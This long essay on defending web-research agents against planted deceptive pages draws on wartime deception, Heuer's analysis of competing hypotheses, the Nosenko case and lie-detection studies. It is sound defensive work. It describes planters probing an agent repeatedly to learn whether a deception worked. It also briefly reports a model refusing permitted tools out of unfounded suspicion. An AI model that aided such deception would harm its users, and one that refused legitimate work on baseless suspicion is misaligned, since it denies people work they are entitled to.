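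People who plant deceptive web pages generally find it much easier to publish false evidence than to hide real evidence. Someone who wants people to think a factory has closed can publish a press release in an afternoon, but he can't delete the company's filings or stop the factory from advertising jobs. At best he can push those pages down the search results. An agent may therefore learn more by looking for the facts he would need to hide than by studying the page he wants it to see.

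R. V. Jones, the physicist who ran scientific intelligence for Britain's Air Ministry during the Second World War, explained how to look for deception. A deceiver has to make the false story consistent in every channel through which the target can observe it, and usually neglects one. In 1943 British bombers began dropping strips of metal foil, which produced echoes on German radar much like those of aircraft in strength but not in movement. The foil drifted with the wind, while a bomber flew at hundreds of kilometers an hour, and German engineers later modified some radars to separate the echoes by speed.

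An agent needs evidence of the plant's closure that reaches the web through a channel other than the news, because more news stories would not add a channel. In the United States, large employers generally have to give 60 days' notice before closing a plant, and many state governments publish these notices. A real closure should also show up in job advertisements, environmental permits and customers' announcements. A deceiver could fake one or two of these, but he would have to think of them first, and some are on government websites that he can't edit.

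People tend not to notice what is missing. Heuer's *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (1981) describes an experiment with fault trees, diagrams of everything that might go wrong with a system. Experts who received an incomplete tree failed to notice missing branches that they should easily have recognized. The remedy is to write down, before searching, what evidence a true claim would leave behind. Heuer adds that the analyst must ask whether anyone could have observed the evidence if it existed. A missing layoff notice is strong evidence only if the law applies to this plant and the state puts its notices online.

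### Why people believe lies that fit

Heuer's main conclusion is that a deceiver does far better by strengthening what the target already believes than by trying to change it. Intelligence usually arrives in small, ambiguous pieces, and people interpret ambiguous evidence in line with their expectations. No single piece is strong enough to overturn an established view, so the analyst fits each one into that view and never considers them all together. Even blatant warnings may not change the target's mind. When British intelligence tried to discredit one of its own double agents so that the Germans would trust the others more, the Germans refused to believe that he had betrayed them.

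Whaley's history of 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968 supports this. Deception succeeded in 91% of the cases where someone attempted it, and 79% of the cases exploited what the target already believed. There was some warning in every case. The 91% probably overstates the deceivers' success, because historians write about dramatic surprises more often than failed tricks, but this bias doesn't as easily explain the role of existing beliefs.

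Collecting more information doesn't reliably help either. According to Heuer, experiments show that additional information generally makes analysts more confident without making them more accurate, because they interpret it the same way as before. People also hold on to a belief after learning its basis was false. In one experiment, people tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and received feedback that had nothing to do with their answers. Even after the experimenters explained this, those who had received praise still thought they were good at the task.

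These findings concern people, but a language model also has something like preconceptions, which come from its training and from the wording of the user's question. If a user asks why the plant closed, the agent may look for reasons without checking whether it closed.

Around 1980, a CIA-sponsored Deception Research Program collected ten maxims for planning military deception, drawing on history, psychology and game theory. The CIA research office that sponsored the program also paid for *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980), to which Heuer contributed. Someone trying to detect deception can use the maxims in reverse, as the table does for six of them.

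| Maxim for the deceiver | What it implies for the target |
|---|---|
| Strengthening an existing belief is easier than changing it (Magruder's principle) | Check a welcome report at least as hard as an unwelcome one |
| Deception is harder when the target has more channels, but more convincing when the deceiver controls more of them (Jones's dilemma) | Look for a channel that the deceiver is unlikely to control |
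| Save the best means of deception until the stakes are high | A good record on small matters is weak evidence on a large one |
| Arrange events so that the target keeps the false belief as long as possible | Reopen early conclusions when late evidence conflicts with them |
| Find out whether the target believes the story | Ask what the deceiver can observe |
| Don't hand over false evidence too easily | The effort it took to find a document is not evidence that it is genuine |

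The maxim about feedback deserves more attention from people who build research agents. A wartime deceiver had to infer from troop movements or intercepted messages whether the enemy believed him. Anyone trying to deceive a public research agent can ask it the same question fifty times and read the answers to see whether the deception worked. An intelligence service would consider this a serious leak, but the operator can't stop it without shutting down the product.

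### Adding the chance of planting to the odds

Suppose that the agent would have a 40% chance of finding the press release if the plant had closed, and a 10% chance, through error, if it were open. The likelihood ratio is 4, and from starting odds of 1 to 9 the chance of closure rises to 31%. Now suppose there is also a 30% chance that someone would plant such a release if the plant were open. The release then appears if somebody plants it, or if nobody does but an error produces it anyway:

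Chance of the release if the plant is open: 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37

L = 0.4 / 0.37 ≈ 1.1

1/9 × 1.1 ≈ 0.12, or an 11% chance that the plant has closed

The agent started at 10%, so it has learned almost nothing from the release. This is because a planted release would look the same as an honest one. The agent does not need to show that the release is fake to reach this result, and it may still think the release is more likely honest than planted.

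Small chances of planting matter less:

| Chance that someone would plant the release if the plant were open | L | Revised chance of closure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 31% |
| 1% | 3.7 | 29% |
| 5% | 2.8 | 23% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 19% |
| 30% | 1.1 | 11% |

If the chance of planting were above one in three, L would fall below 1 and the release would count slightly against closure. That happens only because this planter acts when the plant is open and has no need to lie when it has closed. A careless planter might publish either way. If the chance of planting is 30% in both cases, the release has a probability of 0.58 if the plant has closed and 0.37 if it is open, so L is about 1.6 and the chance of closure is 15%.

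The checklist can help the agent choose a row of the table, though it can't give an exact figure. If the company's customers would switch suppliers on hearing that the plant had closed, a rival has a motive to invent the closure, and an anonymous six-week-old website fits the pattern of past hoaxes. If the plant were small, privately owned and sold only to its parent company, few people would gain from the lie, and 1% might be too high.

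The agent should then ask the same questions about the evidence against closure, because the company may want to keep a closure quiet and could leave a recruitment advertisement online for months. An agent that suspected only the release would be choosing its conclusion in advance. Heuer warns that an analyst who becomes more alert to deception will almost certainly dismiss the evidence that doesn't fit his preconceptions, although a skilled deceiver will have supplied evidence that fits them.

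### Yuri Nosenko and the cost of suspicion

Whaley also found ten cases in which detailed military plans reached the enemy before an attack. The enemy believed all five sets of fake plans and rejected four of the five genuine sets as fakes, so it was right only once in ten cases, which is worse than chance. The sample is tiny and probably biased, because an enemy who believed genuine plans would often have prevented the surprise that brought the case to Whaley's attention. But it shows that a target can be too trusting and too suspicious at once. Heuer adds that in November 1977 Israeli military intelligence judged that President Sadat's offer to visit Jerusalem was most likely cover for an Egyptian attack. Sadat came, and Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in 1979.

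The CIA's worst case of excessive suspicion concerned Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who first spoke to the agency in Geneva in 1962 and defected in early 1964. He said that the KGB had never recruited Lee Harvey Oswald, who had lived in the Soviet Union before he shot President Kennedy. An earlier defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn, had warned that Moscow would send false defectors to discredit him, and senior CIA officers decided that Nosenko was one of them. The CIA held him without trial for more than three years, mostly in solitary confinement, and he never confessed. The agency cleared him in 1968.

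In December 1976 a CIA study examined how this had happened, and the CIA (2019) has since released much of it. The study blames three men: James Angleton, the head of counterintelligence; David Murphy, who ran the division responsible for the Soviet Union; and Murphy's subordinate Tennent Bagley. They believed the KGB was using defectors and supposed agents to carry out a grand deception of the United States. Colleagues called this theory the Monster Plot.

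Nosenko had suggested that the CIA try to recruit two Soviet diplomats he knew, Vladimir Suslov in New York and Vasiliy Vakhrushev in Paris. Other sources independently confirmed that both men might be open to an approach. This would normally have counted in Nosenko's favor, but in a July 1964 memorandum the Soviet division wrote that the other reports about Suslov supported "our suspicion that he is being offered to us". The division also found it suspicious that Moscow had not recalled either man after their friend defected. If Moscow had recalled them, the officers could presumably have called that a show to make Nosenko look genuine.

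Anyone who believed the theory could no longer use corroboration. If the KGB might be behind every source, they could not treat any two sources as independent, and a well-run plot would also produce agreement. Heuer, citing the Nosenko case, calls the assumption of deception "almost immune to disconfirmation". Confirmation of Nosenko's tip was about as likely under a plot as without one, so its likelihood ratio was close to 1. It should have left the officers' suspicion roughly unchanged, but they counted it as further proof of a plot.

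A simple rule of probability exposes the mistake. A person's present belief has to equal the average of the beliefs he expects to hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 30% chance that Nosenko is a plant and an even chance that other sources will confirm his tip. If confirmation would raise the 30% to 40%, then a lack of confirmation has to lower it to 20%:

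0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 20% = 30%

An officer who would grow more suspicious in both cases is not weighing the evidence. A research agent can apply the rule by writing down which result would make it less suspicious before it searches. If it can't think of one, it should not count the search as a test.

The officers' secrecy and lack of method made matters worse. The division had no written criteria for deciding whether a defector was genuine. Bagley called his technique "mirror reading", but the investigators searched thousands of pages without finding a definition. Angleton preferred to explain his theory in conversation and never wrote a complete, documented version, so nobody could check it until he left. Analysts who later examined his staff's files found no support for the theory's central claims.

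According to the study, "nobody knows" how many agents and defectors the CIA lost because of the theory. Almost all the agency's valuable human sources in the Soviet bloc between 1949 and 1970 had volunteered, so by distrusting volunteers it was turning away its best supply of sources. Oleg Penkovsky, one of the most important, had such trouble getting anyone to accept his help that he wrote to both the Queen and President Eisenhower.

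The study is not neutral. It describes Golitsyn's thinking as paranoid, and its investigators looked closely at only a few of the other operations the theory affected. By its own account, the CIA record also covers the FBI's part in the affair "hardly at all". Bagley argued for the rest of his life that Nosenko was a plant, including in a 2007 book. But the objection to his method would apply even if he was right, because a method that gives the same answer whatever the evidence can be right only by luck.

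According to the CIA memoir *Remembering Richards J Heuer*, by 1975 Heuer feared that his position on Nosenko would keep him from rising further in operations, and he considered leaving for a doctorate. Instead, he joined a unit that developed methods for political analysis. The agency later made the opposite mistake, trusting double agents run by Cuba and the KGB.

Language models can also be too suspicious, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 was when it rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons although nobody had planted anything.

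### How many alarms are right

Any detector has trouble with rare events. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 pages, 1% of them planted, and its detector catches 90% of planted pages but wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. It would flag about 9 planted pages and 50 honest ones.

Planted pages flagged: 10 × 0.9 = 9

Honest pages flagged: 990 × 0.05 ≈ 50

Share of alarms that are right: 9 / 59 ≈ 15%

About 17 in every 20 alarms would be false, from a detector that most engineers would be pleased with. The result depends heavily on how common planting is:

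| Share of pages that are planted | Planted pages flagged | Honest pages flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 50 | 2% |
| 1% | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 67% |

A deception alarm may well be right about a page on a new diet pill, but it is almost certainly false for a page on the boiling point of benzene. No single threshold suits every subject, so an agent should take alarms more seriously when it knows it is researching a product that is heavily marketed online.

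Reducing false alarms usually helps more than catching the last few planted pages. If 1% of pages are planted, cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would make about 65% of alarms correct. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 100% instead would bring that share to only 17%.

### How well people and models detect lies in text

Detectors that judge a text by its wording perform far worse than this, and people perform worst. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) summarizes decades of research in which the average person, relying on intuition, detects deception barely better than chance. Most signs of lying are only weakly related to it. People also tend to rely on body language, which is among the least useful signs, though it doesn't distract a reader of web pages.

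Software does better. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) pooled results for 3,653 models from 25 years of research. Their average accuracy was 74.4% when half the statements were lies, so guessing would score 50%. Trained people who score statements by hand for detail and other cues reach 70% or 71%. Because such different methods reach nearly the same accuracy, Loconte and colleagues suspect a ceiling of 70% to 75%.

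Large language models have not raised accuracy. After adjusting for other differences between the studies, Loconte and colleagues estimate an accuracy of 78.7% for large language models, 79.9% for older statistical methods such as logistic regression, and 83.4% for smaller language models of the BERT type. These figures are higher than 74.4% because they reflect the mix of data in the studies, which often contained unequal numbers of lies and truths. The estimate for large language models rests on only 12 reports, so the newest models could be better, but the trend doesn't suggest it.

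Accuracy also fell, from an estimated 81.1% to 76.4%, when researchers tested a model on a different dataset from the one they had trained it on. A research agent is always in that position, because nobody can train its detector on pages that haven't been planted yet. When 90% of the statements were of one kind, the models were right about 84% of the time, less than the 90% they would have scored by always giving the more common answer.

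Suppose a detector correctly classifies 74.4% of planted pages and 74.4% of honest pages. If 10 of 1,000 pages are planted, it will flag about seven of them and 253 honest pages, so only about 3% of the pages it flags will be planted.

The data behind these studies are also weak. Only 12% of the reports used fully verifiable statements, and in about a quarter, researchers inferred which statements were lies from indirect signs, such as the opinions of human judges. More than half of the tasks involved fake reviews or accounts of past experiences. Reviews are close to what some planters write, but a false press release has a different style and often describes no personal experience.

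A detector's mistakes can also depend on how its prompt is worded. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) tested four fairly small models, including GPT-4o mini. With a simple prompt, they tended to call statements truthful, perhaps because they judged whether the content was plausible rather than whether the writer meant it. When asked to reason step by step, they tended to answer "deceptive" instead, and this shift was strongest in Mistral-7B. The larger GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model leaned toward "truthful" with every prompt and were not notably more accurate. All these models are now old, but a developer who adds "think carefully about whether this is deceptive" to a prompt may get more alarms without any gain in accuracy, and should measure the rate of false alarms before trusting them.

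Planters can adapt as well. Pfründer and colleagues found that a language model's rewriting often made a lie look truthful to an automated detector.

Even a perfect lie detector would miss much of what matters to a research agent, because a lie is a statement that the writer believes to be false. The trade reporter who trusted the press release was not lying, and the forum commenter who repeated it may have been sincere too. Both pages would pass, although they contain the planted claim. An agent gains more by asking who benefits from a claim and where it started than by studying the tone of each page.

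How well working agents would do is largely unknown. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies of AI that gathers intelligence from public sources or supports cyber investigations. The researchers in those studies tested agents only with no opponent trying to mislead them, and paid far less attention to verification than to collecting and analyzing material. Experiments with planted pages, such as those by Luo, Zhang and Chen and their colleagues, fill part of this gap for consumer questions.

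### When suspicion is worth its cost

An agent can treat suspicion as it would any other use of time. Let q be the chance that a page is planted, d the chance that a check catches it if so, and f the chance that the check wrongly condemns an honest page. Let H be the harm from believing a planted page, M the harm from losing an honest one, and c the cost of the check. The check is worth making if:

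q × d × H > (1 − q) × f × M + c

With the 1%, 90% and 5% used above, the left side is 0.009 × H and the right side is about 0.05 × M, plus c. Even if c is zero, the check does more harm than good unless believing a planted page is more than five and a half times as bad as losing an honest one. That is probably not the case for a question about where to eat lunch.

The balance changes if an alarm leads to another search instead of a rejection. The agent then keeps the honest page, and M shrinks to the effort of a few extra queries. Even a crude detector can then help the agent decide where to look more closely. The CIA officers had a similar option in November 1964, when they told Richard Helms, then head of the agency's clandestine operations, that they could recruit Vakhrushev, take whatever the KGB was willing to give up and "sort the good from the bad". Helms pointed out that the same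 sorting had already taken months with Nosenko. His objection was reasonable for human sources, but an agent can usually check a web page in seconds.

Heavy suspicion also creates a problem that the formula leaves out. Heuer observes that an analyst who doubts all the evidence has to fall back on his preconceptions. A language model that does the same falls back on its training data, which can't include a plant closure from last month. An agent that distrusted every page about the plant would sound careful but wrongly report that the plant was open.

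Suspicion therefore makes most sense when the answer depends on a single report, a mistake would do serious harm, and someone identifiable would gain from the mistake. It also helps if the agent can name a test that could clear the source. The press release meets these conditions if the user is about to sign a supply contract. The agent can look for the release on the company's website and for a layoff notice on the state's. If the release is on the company's site, it is very unlikely that someone else planted it, and the chance of closure rises well above the 31% the agent would have reached by trusting an anonymous page, because the company knows whether its plant is running. If the state requires a notice and has published none, the missing notice counts against closure, whoever wrote the release.

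## Comparing rival explanations, deception included

After grading its sources, tracing their claims and asking who might be lying, an agent still has to decide what happened. Analysts often do this by picking the most likely explanation and looking for evidence that supports it. Heuer thought this misled them, because most of the evidence they found would usually fit other explanations too. He devised analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), in which an analyst scores each piece of evidence against several explanations and favors the one with the least evidence against it. American and British intelligence organizations recommend ACH to their analysts, although experiments have found little benefit.

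### Heuer's eight steps

Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out the method in eight steps:

1. List the possible explanations, preferably with a group of people who see the problem differently.
2. List the evidence for and against each one, including assumptions and anything that ought to be there but isn't.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. Work across each row, asking how well that item fits each hypothesis.
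4. Reword, add or combine hypotheses where necessary, and take out evidence that doesn't help to choose between them.
5. Work down the columns and rank the hypotheses by how much counts against each.
6. Find the few items that decide the ranking, and ask what would follow if they were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, and not only the winner.
8. Say in advance which future events would change the conclusion.

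The third step differs most from what people do naturally. Heuer illustrates it with a high temperature, which shows a doctor that a patient is ill but hardly helps to identify the illness, because so many illnesses cause a fever. Diagnostic evidence fits one explanation markedly better than another, so its likelihood ratio is far from 1. Heuer says that analysts who fill in a matrix often realize how few items their judgment depends on.

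At the fifth step, the analyst may be able to reject a hypothesis because of a single item that clearly conflicts with it, but no amount of evidence that fits a hypothesis can prove it. Heuer treats the count of conflicting items as only a rough ranking, since some evidence matters more. The analyst makes the decision. If he disagrees with the matrix, he has left out something that influenced him and should add it.

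Heuer also warns against rejecting a hypothesis early just because nothing supports it. Such a hypothesis is unproven, and disproving it takes positive evidence against it. Deception often stays unproven because a competent deceiver leaves little sign of it, so Heuer would keep that hypothesis at least until a systematic search had found nothing. His example is India's 1998 nuclear tests. American intelligence had reported no indication beforehand that India would test soon. He argues that analysts using ACH would have listed the hypothesis that India was preparing a test and hiding the preparations, then asked whether they could expect to see any evidence of it. Heuer wrote this after the tests, when the missing hypothesis was easy to name, so the example illustrates the method but doesn't show that it works.

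When deception is a serious possibility, Heuer suggests marking each item of evidence by how easily somebody could fake or hide it. At the sixth step of ACH, the analyst should also consider the items that decide the conclusion from the point of view of the opponent's deception planner. Christopher Elsaesser and Frank Stech later developed a version of ACH for counter-deception, which means noticing that an opponent is trying to mislead and finding out what he is hiding. Their version adds the hypothesis that an opponent staged the evidence, and the analyst looks for evidence that a deceiver could not easily fake.

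### The chemical plant in a matrix

For the plant case, the agent might start with three hypotheses: the plant has closed; it is open and somebody made an honest mistake; or it is open and somebody deliberately spread a false story. Suppose the agent has now checked the dates and found that the company filing and the newspaper item both appeared after the supposed closing date.

| Evidence | Closed | Open, honest mistake | Open, planted story | Could an outsider fake it? |
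|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press release announcing the closure (B) | Fits | Fits | Fits | Easily |
| Trade-press story resting on B (C) | Fits | Fits | Fits | Easily, if the reporter trusts the release |
| Forum comment repeating B (D) | Fits | Fits | Fits | Easily |
| B's website is six weeks old and names no owner | Against | Slightly against | Fits | Yes, but an older site would serve him better |
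| Filing mentions no closure (A) | Against | Fits | Fits | Hardly |
| Newspaper item about hiring (E) | Against | Fits | Fits | With difficulty |

The fourth step removes all three pages that announce a closure, because each hypothesis already explains why the press release exists and the other two pages only repeat it. The filing and the newspaper item help distinguish a closed plant from an open one, but only the website helps distinguish a mistake from a planted story. A company closing a plant would normally announce it on its own site, and honest mistakes appear on both old and new sites, whereas someone planting a story may well need a new one.

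By Heuer's count, closure has three items against it, an honest mistake has one and a planted story has none. The sixth step shows how easily this result could change. If the filing turned out to be older than the supposed closure, and the newspaper had copied an old recruitment advertisement, both items would fit all three hypotheses, leaving closure and an honest mistake with one item each against them. The result would also weaken if the agent added a fourth hypothesis, that the company has closed the plant and is keeping it quiet, since that would explain both the filing and the hiring. If the agent never lists this hypothesis, scoring the others more carefully won't reveal it.

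A search for a layoff notice would help settle whether the plant has closed, but not whether an error or a lie produced the story. Honest mistakes tend to grow out of a real event, such as a maintenance shutdown or the closure of another plant with a similar name, and lies usually don't. The agent should therefore search for shutdowns at the company's other sites in the weeks before the release. Finding one would favor a mistake. Finding none would only slightly favor a planted story, because small shutdowns often go unreported. More coverage of the supposed closure wouldn't help distinguish the two, since people repeat mistakes and lies alike.

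The user only asked whether the plant had closed, and both explanations give the same answer. It still matters which one is true, because someone who planted one page may have planted others that the agent is relying on.

The agent shouldn't conclude that a planted story is the most likely explanation just because nothing counts against it. As in the Nosenko case, a vague hypothesis of deception can explain almost any evidence, so it will rank first in most matrices. Analysts can also protect a view they already hold by dismissing contrary evidence as deception. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) describes a 1989 study in which Army intelligence analysts guessed where an enemy would attack and then read further reports. They often treated reports that contradicted their guess as neutral, and sometimes as deliberate deception.

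One remedy is to make the hypothesis specific. "A rival planted the release to win over the plant's customers" predicts that a rival exists and sells to the same customers, so evidence can count against it.

Another is to consider how common planting is, which the count ignores. Suppose, as before, that an honest error would produce such a release 10% of the time if the plant were open and nobody had planted one. Suppose also that an anonymous new website is three times as likely with a planted story as with a mistake. If the chance of planting is 1%, the odds of a planted story against a mistake are:

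0.01 / (0.99 × 0.1) × 3 ≈ 0.3

A mistake is still more than three times as likely, although the matrix ranks it lower. If the chance of planting is 30%, the odds are:

0.3 / (0.7 × 0.1) × 3 ≈ 13

Now a planted story is about 13 times as likely as a mistake. The matrix is identical in both cases.

### What trials with people found

The clearest sign that ACH can help comes from the experiment by Cheikes and colleagues, republished in a journal in 2008 with Lehner as first author. Twenty-four employees of a research company, half of them with experience as intelligence analysts, judged three explanations for the 1989 explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa: a crewman had rammed the powder bags too hard, friction had set off the powder, or the gun captain had planted a device. They read 60 pieces of evidence in four batches. The early batches favored the ramming accident and the device, but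 by the end friction had the least evidence against it, according to the researchers' own ratings. Twelve participants filled in a matrix as they read, and the other 12 did so only after the last batch.

Cheikes and colleagues measured bias as the correlation between a person's confidence in an explanation and the ratings he gave the next batch of evidence for it. A correlation of 0 would mean no bias. Among people with no experience as analysts, it was 0.19 for those using ACH and 0.77 for the rest. That difference is large, but one group had only seven people and the other five. Among experienced analysts, the correlation was 0.30 with ACH and 0.18 without, which was not a significant difference. ACH also didn't significantly weaken people's attachment to their first impression. At the end, both groups still had the most confidence in the ramming accident.

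Robert Folker of the US Air Force ran an earlier trial, and accounts of its results conflict. The Federation of American Scientists (2006) reported that he found a significant advantage for ACH over less formal approaches. Cheikes and colleagues call his results mixed because the method helped analysts with one problem but not with another.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, ran a larger trial with 50 British intelligence analysts. Half received a half-day's training in ACH and instructions to use it. All 50 judged which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to, based on 12 facts about him, such as the language he spoke. The analysts knew how common each fact was in each tribe, and that the tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. By Bayes' rule, the third tribe was the most likely, at 46%.

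| What the analysts did | Trained in ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Considered how diagnostic the evidence was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Tested how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own scoring | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

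The training changed how the analysts worked but not how often they were right. It taught them to look for diagnostic evidence, and it seems to have drawn their attention away from the population figures, which ACH doesn't use. Most of them also ignored ACH's central rule, which is to rank hypotheses solely by the evidence against them. Only five ranked the tribes that way, while 19 added up the evidence for and against each one.

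Sixteen of the 25 untrained analysts drew a matrix without being told to, so the trial tested training in ACH more than it tested the use of a matrix.

In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) analyzed the same analysts' probabilities and again found that ACH did not improve accuracy. But adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then combining them across analysts, cut the average error by 61%. A developer could try something similar by running an agent several times and averaging its answers, although runs of the same model are likely to share mistakes that different people would not.

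In the trial closest to an agent's work, Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, recruited 227 Canadian graduates online and gave them six graffiti cases. For each case, participants judged whether a suspect was a gang member or a street artist, using a background check and two informants with Admiralty grades of A1, C3 or F3. Three of the cases mirrored the other three, so a consistent person would give mirror-image answers.

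ACH did not improve performance on any measure. Answers to the mirror-image cases differed by an average of 22 percentage points with ACH and 18 without, a small difference at the edge of statistical significance. Both groups were also far too cautious. Their answers, adjusted to add up to 100%, were an average of 13 points away from 50%, while answers calculated from their own interpretations of the grades were an average of 33 points away.

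The ACH group also gave weight to evidence that should have had none. If a person thinks an informant is as likely to be wrong as right, the informant's claim can't favor either hypothesis. In the matrices, such claims still had about a third of the effect of a claim certain to be true. An agent could easily make the same mistake by marking an anonymous web page as "consistent with closure" only because it mentions a closure.

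Karvetski and Mandel summarize two other experiments that matter for web research. Whitesmith (2019) found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people received evidence. In a 2020 study by Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, people using ACH tended to score two perfectly correlated facts as if they were independent, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. A matrix with a row for every page would therefore reintroduce circular reporting, unless the agent merges reports with a common origin before scoring.

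### The objections and the case for a record

Critics object first that ACH's instructions are vague. They don't define "consistent", so one analyst may take it to mean that the evidence is likely if the hypothesis is true, and another that the hypothesis is likely given the evidence. A technique with many loosely defined steps may make judgments less consistent, and Karvetski and Mandel credit Chang and colleagues (2018) with the term "noise neglect" for the intelligence community's failure to consider this. The British and Canadian results give the objection some support.

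Counting only the evidence against each hypothesis also throws information away. Suppose three independent items of evidence fit both of two hypotheses, but each item is twice as likely under the first. The matrix shows a tie, but the combined likelihood ratio is 2 × 2 × 2, or 8, in favour of the first. Heuer partly anticipates this by letting analysts fill each cell with the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true. If they multiply the probabilities in each column together and by the hypothesis's prior probability, they are using Bayes' rule. This seems the best version for an agent, though it works only if the items are independent and the probability estimates are reasonable. In a British defence manual cited by Dhami and colleagues, analysts estimate much the same probabilities but add the scores instead of multiplying them.

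Heuer's main defense of ACH is that a matrix leaves a record. He concedes that ACH can't guarantee a correct answer, but says that it guarantees "an appropriate process of analysis", and that colleagues who disagree can use the matrix to find exactly where. The claim about process is hard to maintain when most of the trained analysts didn't follow the process. The claim about finding disagreements is stronger, because nine of the trained analysts reached conclusions that didn't match their matrices, and a supervisor could have discovered this by reading the page. An untrained analyst who only wrote down an answer would have given the supervisor much less to check.

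The trials also didn't test how well ACH helps people come up with hypotheses, which is the part that matters most for deception. Cheikes, Dhami and Karvetski and their colleagues all told participants which hypotheses to consider, so none of these experiments could show whether the method helps people think of one they would have missed. Dhami and colleagues mention a study of 27 engineers in which ACH didn't consistently produce more hypotheses than two other techniques. Nobody was trying to fool the participants either, and the captured man in the British trial had even taken a truth serum. Dhami and colleagues see no reason why ACH should do better on harder, more ambiguous problems when it fails on an easy one. That is a fair presumption about scoring hypotheses, but it has little bearing on whether it helps to include "somebody staged this" among them.

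### When language models use these techniques

A language model can fill in a matrix within seconds, and it need not observe Heuer's practical limit of about seven hypotheses. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such techniques help models think of hypotheses. They removed the conclusions from 988 finished documents, including accident reports, research papers and financial filings, and asked 15 models to propose explanations or predictions worth investigating. Another model compared the answers in pairs, and each of the 15 models received a rating based on these comparisons. The resulting ranking was very close to that of human experts.

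Each model did the task once directly and once with a library of 12 techniques it could choose from. The techniques came from Heuer and Pherson's textbook and included ACH. They raised the rating of Kimi K2.5 by 88 points and lowered that of Claude Opus 4.6 by nearly 60. Without the techniques, the best model was rated about 365 points above the worst.

Across all 15 models, a model's initial strength had almost no relation to how much it gained or lost from the techniques. A developer therefore can't predict the effect from how good a model is, and has to test the particular model. The two extreme results do fit Karvetski and Mandel's suggestion that ACH might harm the best analysts most and perhaps help the worst, because Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rating without the techniques and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the highest.

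The benchmark doesn't isolate ACH from the other 11 techniques. It rates the quality of the hypotheses but doesn't check whether a model later settles on the right one, and the documents contain no planted evidence. One way the techniques did harm was through what Zhong and colleagues call "candidate compression", where a model apparently narrows its list of hypotheses too far on the way to its final answer. This would be a serious fault in counter-deception, since deception is often among the less obvious possibilities.

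An experiment with the much older GPT-4 suggests the same. In *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?*, Li, Bonepalli and Mohanty (2026) gave the model ten documents about a fictional terrorist plot. When they asked only for hypotheses, it covered 6 of the relevant facts and 10 of the 15 hypotheses in the answer key. When they made it follow a fixed series of steps, it covered 9 facts but only 3 hypotheses. This was one small puzzle, and the steps were not those of ACH, but the structure seems to have helped the model cover the facts while narrowing the range of explanations it produced. It may be safer to have a model list hypotheses freely before introducing the matrix.

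Better organization doesn't necessarily improve reasoning either. In *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents*, Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues (2024) gave models a memory that linked related reports into trees. On one training exercise for analysts, the score for telling relevant reports from irrelevant ones rose from 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect, but the models' accounts of the plot were still superficial. The newest model tested dates from 2024, so current ones may well do better.

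More recent evidence suggests that agents still have trouble using what they find. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) examined 6,596 experiments that agents ran before settling on the cause of a fault. Only 24.1% of the experiments they chose could separate the true cause from an alternative, compared with 19.2% of experiments chosen at random. The agents still came across this kind of evidence in nearly every session. They typically ran 16 more experiments afterwards, so they had time to use it, but they mostly didn't change their diagnosis in response.

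A matrix might help by making the agent record such evidence against every hypothesis. But the agent could still ignore the matrix, as some of the British analysts did. It could also fill in the matrix to suit an answer it already favors. The matrix and the conclusion would then agree, and a reader would mistake the matrix for the reason behind the conclusion.

Dividing the work may make it harder for an agent to favor the answer it already has. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (Marozzo, 2026) describes a diagnostic system in which one component maintains the rival hypotheses and another challenges the current explanation and looks for questions that would distinguish it from the others. The system has to cite evidence for its final choice, which then goes through a separate check. An agent could similarly score each row of a matrix in a fresh session that contains the evidence and the hypotheses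 but not the answer so far.

A developer can test whether the matrix has any effect by running the agent on the same pages with and without it, several times each, and comparing the answers. Changing a deciding fact is a more direct test. In the plant case, the developer could move the date of the filing to before the supposed closure and change nothing else. The agent should then mark the filing as fitting all three hypotheses and become less sure that the plant is open. If it changes the mark but gives the same probability, the matrix is not influencing its answer.

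## Telling the reader how good the sources are

A user who reads that the plant is probably still open has not seen the agent's grades, its matrix or most of the pages it read. Before signing a supply contract, the user needs to know how much evidence supports the answer and what could overturn it. Intelligence analysts write for readers in the same position, and American analysts have official rules on what to tell them.

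### What the American directives require

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, sets these rules in two directives. Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), covers analysis, and Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, covers sources.

Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain the uncertainty in each major judgment, and separate the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments. They should also assess other plausible explanations. ODNI tells them not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

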